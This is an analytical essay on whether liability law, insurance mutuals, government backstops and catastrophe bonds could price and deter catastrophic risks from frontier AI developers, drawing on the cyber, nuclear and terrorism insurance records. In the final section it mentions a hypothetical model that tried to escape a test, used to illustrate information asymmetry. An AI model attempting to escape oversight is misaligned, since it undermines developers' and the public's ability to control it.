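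Juries would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that they rely on experts and on tests of the model's capabilities, using only what the developer could have known when it trained or released the model. If one expert put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 0.01% and another at 1%, N would range from $45 million to $4.5 billion. The Constitution may be another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and the punitive award in the example would be 45 times the compensation.

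Other scholars would use lawsuits mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability acts directly on the main problem, that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. His case is strong in principle, but developers can respond only to damages they can predict, and a hundredfold disagreement about N would make that very hard.

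### Will insurers reward safety?

Schwarcz has since applied his doubts about private regulation to AI. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) predict that insurers will base premiums on a company's revenue and industry, as most cyber insurers do. Such prices may be accurate enough to keep an insurer solvent, but a company that spent millions on safety would pay the same premium as a careless competitor with the same revenue.

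Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, blame this partly on a lack of data and of evidence about which safeguards work. They add that few insurers employ people who could assess an AI system, and that customers and brokers press insurers to keep assessments short. They make an exception for risks that are easier to count, such as driverless car crashes.

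Trout replied to them that every new risk starts without data, and that insurers can at least test AI systems cheaply, which they could not do with the first nuclear reactors. This is a fair answer for common failures, but much less so for rare ones, which even tens of thousands of tests can miss.

Trout also argues that crude premiums can do some good. If the premium rises with usage, companies have a reason to use risky systems less, even if the insurer knows nothing about their safeguards. This is true, but at 5% of the limit, the premium for even $20 billion of cover would add less than 2% to the costs of a developer that spends $60 billion a year. It would also slow a cautious developer as much as a reckless one.

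A more promising reply is that insurers can require basic safeguards without knowing exactly how much each is worth. They would still need to choose the right ones, but they can correct a bad choice when policies renew, whereas a legislature might take years.

The two sides disagree most about catastrophes. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to exclude them or sell very little cover. Trout thinks insurers with a lot of money at stake would be strongly motivated to study the risk and inspect their customers. Both could be right, because insurers have little reason to study a catastrophe unless they have to cover it.

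Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules that make companies report harms and test their systems before anything goes wrong, although they admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers. They praise California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which makes large developers disclose their risks and safeguards. The Act caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of such an incident would face an expected fine of at most $1,000 a year, which is too small to deter it. Trout also supports the law, because insurers and courts could use the information it produces.

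## What happened in cyber, nuclear and terrorism insurance, and the AI proposals drawn from it

Insurers have faced new and poorly understood hazards before. Their record with cyberattacks, nuclear accidents and terrorism is some of the best evidence on whether they could price AI catastrophes and help prevent them. Most proposals for insuring frontier AI developers copy a feature of one of these markets.

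### Cyber insurance and the ransomware shock

Insurers began selling specialised cyber policies in the late 1990s, but for years many cyber losses fell on other policies whose prices didn't account for them. In 2017 the NotPetya malware cost insurers about $3 billion, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. The drug company Merck alone sought roughly $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. According to CSIS, Merck won on appeal in 2023 and settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

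Trout treats 2017 as a success for cyber insurers because they paid out 32.4% of their premiums, a smaller share than in earlier years. But claims on property policies do not count towards the cyber loss ratio, so that figure leaves out much of the damage.

Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that asked whether a company used safeguards such as encryption or multi-factor login. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the forms often missed how the company had set up these safeguards. A company that required multi-factor login for email, but not for its backup servers, could truthfully say it used it. Insurers competing hard for customers also had little reason to ask for more. Trout and colleagues think that if reinsurers and supervisors had insisted on minimum requirements earlier, multi-factor login might have spread in time to limit the attacks that followed.

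In 2019 and 2020 insurers received far more ransomware claims than they expected, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff date the start of the surge to 2019, before the pandemic lockdowns began, so the pandemic does not fully excuse the insurers' pricing. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly secured systems and gave criminals new fears to exploit. His explanation implies that insurers had priced cyber risk reasonably well but failed to foresee a pandemic.

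Insurers corrected the mistake fairly quickly. They raised prices, and many now require basic controls such as multi-factor login. Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to roughly their earlier levels. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion in 2024, but early reports suggested it did not cause another large rise in prices.

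Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers have stayed profitable partly by excluding or capping catastrophic losses. Businesses with cyber insurance recover only 28% of their losses in an average breach, Trout and colleagues report, and insurers pass about half of their cyber premiums on to reinsurers.

### Safer customers, or better-chosen ones?

The main evidence that cyber insurers have made anyone safer is NAIC data on the loss ratios of the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups from 2018 to 2024. Trout and colleagues sorted the groups into quartiles by their results. The best quartile consistently had loss ratios more than 20% below the market's. The gap between the best and worst quartiles widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, and the worst quartile's ratio peaked at 101%. The paper concludes that careful underwriting and help with security lead to fewer and smaller claims,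 though an insurer can be profitable without making anyone safer.

However, sorting insurers by their results guarantees that the best quarter will look good. Suppose 20 equally skilled insurers had loss ratios that differed only by luck, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The best five would average about 48 points lower than the worst five. A year with more large claims would widen the gap without any difference in skill. The results would be more convincing if the same insurers had the lowest loss ratios year after year. Corvus, which combines insurance with security services, did report a loss ratio of 36%, but insurers with bad results are less likely to advertise them.

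Even a lasting difference could have other causes, such as higher premiums. If two insurers each pay $6 million in claims, the one that collects $10 million in premiums has a loss ratio of 60%, and the one that collects $15 million has a loss ratio of 40%. An insurer can also reduce its claims by turning customers away. If 100 of its 1,000 customers cause half of its claims and it refuses to renew their policies, its claims will halve, even though those 100 companies are no safer than before.

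A survey of German businesses measures losses directly, which avoids the problem with prices. Trout and colleagues, citing a report by the insurer Allianz, say that cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured businesses and by about 250% across the economy. This is the best evidence that cyber insurance reduces harm, but selection could still explain some of the difference. If insurers became choosier during those years, badly protected companies would have dropped out of the insured group, and their losses would no longer have counted towards its total.

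Insurers' requirements probably did help, since a company that installs multi-factor login to get cover is harder to break into. Insurers could measure how much each safeguard helps by comparing companies' claims before and after they adopted it, but their files often don't record which safeguards a company had. Schwarcz and Wolff report that one reason is that the lawyers whom insurers supply to oversee investigations sometimes don't want anyone to write down which safeguards were missing. This may save an insurer money on one claim, but the insurer loses evidence it needs to price thousands of other policies.

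Any such gains also have to be set against the attacks that insurers may have encouraged by paying ransoms.

### What AI insurers could copy from cyber

The cyber record has led to proposals for sharing data earlier. Major cyber insurers did not form a data-sharing company, CyberAcuView, until 2021. Like Trout and colleagues, CSIS proposes an anonymous database for minor AI incidents and mandatory reporting of severe ones. CSIS would also bar the use of mandatory reports in lawsuits, which would give lawyers less reason to suppress them. But injured people could lose access to useful evidence. Illinois has already adopted part of this idea in a law signed in July 2026, which requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

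CSIS also supports a deadline for ending silent AI cover, like the one Lloyd's set for cyber. As an example of the potential cost of silent cover, it cites a Delaware judge's February 2026 ruling that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

Its most ambitious proposal is for governments to license independent organisations to verify companies' AI systems, so that insurers would not have to rely on questionnaires. The idea comes from Fathom, a non-profit that paid for the CSIS report. Several bills would adopt some version of it:

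| Measure | Status in 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut Public Act 26-100 | Signed in June; pilot starts in July 2027 | Licenses up to five verifiers; courts give their findings some weight |
| Ohio House Bill 628 | In committee in August | Courts presume that a verified company is not liable |
| California Senate Bill 813 | Before the legislature | Gives certified systems a safe harbour from liability |

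US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced a bill that would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Legal protection would encourage companies to get verified, but it would also make premiums harder to interpret. Under the Ohio bill, a victim could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of something like intentional misconduct or lying to the verifier. A verified company's premium would then fall partly because its victims could recover less, even if its AI was no safer. The Connecticut and Ohio bills bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check, but a conflict of interest remains if companies can still choose and pay their verifiers.

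AI insurers have some advantages over cyber insurers when AI fails by accident. A chatbot that invents refund policies doesn't adapt to get around a company's safeguards, as criminals do when their targets improve their defences. Companies can also share details of most AI errors without helping attackers. Neither advantage applies when someone uses AI to attack. AI insurers also have less time to learn, because data on AI failures can become outdated within months, while cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

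Cyber insurance is also a poor guide to catastrophes caused by frontier developers, because those would mainly hurt people outside the company. A hacked company usually suffers much of the damage itself, so it already wants to prevent attacks, and its insurer helps it do so.

### How nuclear insurance works

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI in this respect, because the worst accidents harm people who have no connection to the plant. American utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants until they could get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance and limited their liability. It also channelled claims to the plant's operator, so victims do not have to work out whether the operator, the reactor's designer or a parts supplier should pay.

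The money now comes in layers:

1. A pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, pays up to about $500 million.
2. The operators of all the country's reactors together pay up to about $13 billion more, whoever had the accident. They pay only after an accident happens.
3. The government deals with anything above that.

The industry has about 95 reactors, so its $13 billion comes to nearly $140 million per reactor. If an accident cost $5 billion, the insurers would pay $500 million and the operators would share the remaining $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor.

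The government's layer is less definite than the other two. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which recommends nuclear power as a model for AI, notes that the Act caps liability at the most insurance the industry can get. Above that cap, Congress has promised to find a way to compensate victims, but it has not set money aside. Japan's government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima accident cost well over $100 billion, which would exhaust the first two layers several times over.

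The insurers' pool inspects each plant and can add a surcharge to its premium, so premiums can differ by up to about 40%. Trout reports that the insurers' ratings agree fairly well with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's findings and with a confidential safety index that the industry keeps. The inspectors therefore appear to be measuring safety, although the commission's power to shut plants down gives them a much stronger reason to be careful than a surcharge does.

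The nuclear industry did more to police itself after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which showed operators how much they could lose from damage to their own plants. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares records of what has gone wrong. A mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), backs the institute and charges good operators lower premiums. Trout and colleagues credit this arrangement with much of the sharp fall in serious incidents since then. It probably helped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, so nobody can be sure how much.

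### Did nuclear insurers know the odds?

Trout and colleagues call nuclear insurers' pricing in the 1970s "remarkably accurate", because the insurers' estimate of one serious accident per 400 years of reactor operation proved better than the estimate of one per 20,000 years in the government's 1975 Rasmussen Report.

Suppose a country's reactors have run for 400 years between them. The chance of at least one serious accident would be:

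- 63% if the true rate is 1 in 400
- 28% if the true rate is 1 in 1,200
- 2% if the true rate is 1 in 20,000

American reactors had run for several hundred years in total when one at Three Mile Island partly melted down. That one accident was strong evidence against the Rasmussen Report, but it could not distinguish a rate of 1 in 400 per reactor-year from a rate of 1 in 1,200.

Since then, American reactors have run for a combined total of more than 4,000 years without another meltdown. At a rate of 1 in 400, they should have had about ten. Either the plants became much safer or the insurers' figure was too high from the start.

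The 1-in-400 figure is also indirect, because the 1981 study that produced it worked backwards from premiums. A premium has to cover expenses, profit and the cost of capital as well as expected losses. If expected losses made up only a third of the amount the study attributed to accidents, the insurers' real estimate was closer to 1 in 1,200. The study appeared two years after Three Mile Island, so the premiums it used may already have reflected the accident.

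The insurers still came far closer than the government, which is encouraging given how little data they had. They probably did so by being cautious rather than precise, and their low policy limits capped their losses if they were wrong. Trout notes that the pool now passes less of its risk to reinsurers, a sign of growing confidence. But the pool has not substantially raised its maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

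### A mutual for AI developers

Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier developers form a mutual like NEIL to insure one another against catastrophes. If five developers split losses equally and one caused $20 billion of damage, the other four would each pay $4 billion, so they would have a financial reason to care about that developer's safeguards. They would also understand those safeguards better than any ordinary insurer. The mutual could pay for safety research that no single member would fund.

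The same paper describes a broader version of this idea, shared residual liability, which the legal scholar Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed in 2025. If a developer could not pay for a catastrophe it caused, the rest of the industry would have to pay what remained. Take the developer with $50 billion in assets and a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $500 billion of harm, which could halve that chance for $100 million a year. On its own, it would save only $25 million a year by doing so. If four other developers of the same size had to contribute up to $50 billion each, the precaution would save them $25 million each as well:

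5 × $25 million = $125 million a year

The five developers together would now gain from the precaution, but none would gain enough to pay for it alone. They would need a body like the mutual to require it or share the cost.

But shared liability has serious drawbacks. In this example, a disaster would bankrupt all five developers, including the careful ones, and still leave half the damage unpaid. A reckless startup with few assets could impose enormous risks on its richer competitors. Those competitors would want the power to stop it, and they might use that power against safe startups too.

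A mutual would also be harder to run for AI than for nuclear power. Most utilities had regional monopolies when they set up their inspection system, so they lost little by showing one another their mistakes. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard the details of their models. NEIL also insures its members against damage to their own plants, which they badly want to avoid, whereas an AI mutual would mainly insure harm to outsiders.

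Developers are therefore unlikely to form a mutual unless a law pushes them to. Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would require them to buy a large amount of cover for a short list of catastrophic risks, and would bar them from buying it from their own captives. He hopes this would lead to a mutual or to a pool like American Nuclear Insurers. Keeping the mandate narrow is sensible because, if the law required a little insurance against everything, developers could comply by insuring themselves against copyright suits and chatbot errors, and insurers would learn nothing about catastrophes.

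The mandate would work mainly through the insurer's conditions rather than its prices. Even $20 billion of cover would justify a discount of only $10 million a year for the $100 million precaution. But a developer that could not operate without insurance would have to take the precaution if its insurer insisted. That would give one private organisation something close to the power to license frontier models. If the largest developers owned the organisation, they could use this power to keep out new competitors or set lenient conditions for themselves, so the government would have to supervise it closely.

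### Who would be liable?

A mandate would achieve little unless developers were liable for catastrophes. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, a bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 would instead protect frontier developers from civil liability when someone uses their models to kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, or to do at least $1 billion of property damage. Under such a law, an insurer would have almost no reason to charge for a catastrophe, however likely it was.

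The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published model bills in July that would move the law the other way. Future of Life Institute (2026) argues for holding frontier developers strictly liable, partly because victims know too little about what happens inside a developer to prove negligence. Its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would also make everyone in the supply chain "jointly and severally" liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them.

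Joint liability helps victims, but it is the opposite of the nuclear system, which channels liability to one company. If a bank's chatbot caused $100 million of harm, the model's developer, the company that built the chatbot and the bank might each need $100 million of insurance against the same loss. Under channelling, only one of them would buy that cover, and insurers would know whose safeguards to inspect. Trout and colleagues, drawing on Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), think channelling would make AI catastrophes easier to insure. But channelling would also give the other companies less reason to be careful, unless the liable company could recover money from them by contract.

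Nuclear power and AI also differ in deeper ways. An inspector can visit every large reactor in the United States because there are fewer than 100, but an AI model can run in millions of places, and anyone can copy it if its weights are public. According to Trout and colleagues, the cycle of building a system, using it and learning from the results takes about 50 years for a nuclear plant and about eight months for an AI agent, so a rating that stays useful for years at a reactor might be worthless by the time an AI policy comes up for renewal.

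Nuclear accidents are also easier to recognise than AI incidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects insurers and policyholders to argue over what counts as an "AI incident". Instruments can detect a release of radiation and trace it to a plant, but an AI system that helped someone design a virus may leave no such trace. *Catastrophic Liability* accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear than those of nuclear accidents, but says that research on AI risks is narrowing the gap.

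### Terrorism insurance after September 11

Hemenway (2026) explains in *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* that standard commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism before September 2001. Insurers typically charged nothing extra for this coverage. The September 11 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, more than any previous event.

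Many insurers responded by excluding terrorism, and others raised prices enormously. Chicago's O'Hare Airport's cost per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Lenders required developers of large buildings to have terrorism insurance, so construction projects stalled, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026).

Trout concludes that insurers price risks fairly well once they have recognised them, and fail when an event is outside anything they have considered. He treats September 11 as an event of the second kind, but this distinction is easier to draw afterwards. Terrorists had already caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars in the United States and elsewhere, and American insurers had barely reacted. They knew about terrorism but had not thought hard enough about how bad it could get, and many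 insurers are in a similar position with AI today.

Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (summarised in InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). Insurers must offer terrorism cover, but businesses need not buy it. After a large attack, an insurer currently pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the Treasury pays 80% of anything above that.

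Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of such premiums faces $500 million of claims:

Insurer: $200 million + 0.20 × $300 million = $260 million

Treasury: 0.80 × $300 million = $240 million

If better security at its customers' buildings would have prevented $100 million of those losses, the insurer would have saved only $20 million and the Treasury $80 million. The insurer therefore has much less reason to press its customers to improve their security. The Treasury also charges insurers nothing in advance. It can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial policies, but policyholders pay it regardless of how good their security is.

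Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy, and cite a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence that it has created moral hazard. They also credit it with bringing private insurers back into the market. Britain's terrorism scheme, Pool Re, gives insurers somewhat better incentives because it charges them for protection before any attack.

Congress meant the American terrorism insurance backstop to last three years but has renewed it four times. When it briefly lapsed in December 2014, exclusions that insurers had filed in advance took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. AI exclusions that insurers have filed but not yet used could remove cover almost as quickly after a large AI loss.

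The programme will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress acts. In June 2026 the House voted 373–15 to extend it for seven years and to raise the minimum loss for an attack to qualify as terrorism from $5 million to $10 million, starting in 2029 (Roundtable Weekly, *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization*, 2026). The Senate passed its own extension by unanimous consent on September 28 (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). The next day, the two chambers still had to settle their differences over the thresholds (Rosanes, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*, 2026). This history suggests that insurers would come to depend on a temporary backstop for AI too.

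### A state backstop for AI

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI catastrophes modelled on Price-Anderson rather than the terrorism programme. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, developers would together pay the next few tens of billions, and the government would pay the rest. Congress would wait for better data on AI losses before setting the exact terms. It would also have to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who decides whether one has happened, to avoid a dispute like Merck's.

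The price the government charges for the backstop matters more than the number of layers. Suppose the backstop covers the developer that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. Insurers pay the first $500 million, five developers split the next $20 billion equally, and the government pays the remaining $479.5 billion. The government's expected cost is about $480 million a year.

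| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving from the $100 million precaution |
|---|---|
| No insurance or backstop | $25 million |
| Free backstop that protects the developer's other assets | About $2 million |
| Backstop with a fee that halves when the risk halves | About $242 million |

A free backstop would make the developer less careful than it would be with no insurance, because its share of the losses from a disaster would fall from $50 billion to about $4 billion. A fee that accurately tracked the risk would give it almost the full incentive to take the precaution. But if the government did not know whether the yearly chance of a disaster was 0.01% or 1%, the right fee could be anywhere from $48 million to $4.8 billion.

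The government might still be able to set this fee better than a private insurer could. Trout and colleagues point out that the government can run classified tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons or attack computer networks. It could give insurers summary scores from those tests and make developers meet security requirements in return for its protection.

CSIS argues that if AI turns out to be insurable, the backstop will never pay out and so will cost nothing. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey do expect worries about AI's insurability to prove exaggerated. But the government's promise to pay can change developers' behaviour even if it never has to pay. A better argument for the backstop is that the government could charge developers for a rescue they may already expect for free. The US government has even made a small profit from Price-Anderson.

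The terrorism programme is a misleading precedent in one important respect, because it protects businesses that terrorists might attack but that did not create the danger. An AI backstop would protect the companies whose products might cause the disaster, so offering them the same generous terms would subsidise the risk they create.

China's state support for AI insurance is mainly meant to help businesses adopt AI faster, according to CSIS, so it is a weak test of whether state insurance can prevent catastrophes. In March 2026 four government agencies published guidelines that name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for a national system of risk reserves. The first pilot zones are around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area. PICC, a state-controlled insurer, already covers some claims that AI-generated content infringes intellectual property or harms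 someone's reputation.

### What a catastrophe bond could reveal

Insurers can also raise money for disasters by selling catastrophe bonds to investors. Suppose an AI mutual sells $500 million of one-year bonds. The investors' money goes into a trust, which holds safe government debt paying 4%. The mutual pays the investors another 5%, so they earn $45 million if there is no disaster. If an AI system causes more than $20 billion of damage during the year, the mutual takes the money in the trust to pay claims, and the investors lose their whole investment.

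The price of the bond gives a rough estimate of how likely investors think the disaster is. An investor who cared only about average returns would be indifferent between this bond and the government debt if:

(1 − p) × 1.09 = 1.04

p ≈ 4.6%

But investors usually want much more than their expected loss. If they wanted three times their expected loss, the same bond would imply a probability of about 1.7%. They might want an even larger margin for AI, since one attraction of catastrophe bonds is that hurricanes rarely affect the stock market, but an AI catastrophe probably would.

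Changes in the price could be more informative than its level. If the extra interest investors demanded rose from 5% to 8% in the week a developer released a new model, they would be betting that the world had become more dangerous. Trout and colleagues cite Reti and Weil's proposal to use catastrophe bonds for this purpose, because a market can combine information that many people hold separately.

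Developers hold most of the information that investors need to price the risk. A developer that knows its model tried to escape a test has a strong incentive to insure the risk at a price set by investors who don't know. Investors who suspect this will demand a high return from every developer, including the careful ones. Bonds that cover the whole industry would reduce the problem, but their price would no longer reflect differences in risk between developers.

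Catastrophe bonds are also expensive, because investors have to put up the full amount in advance. They supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Trout and colleagues doubt that the bonds could replace audits and underwriting, because investors would still need that work done to value them.
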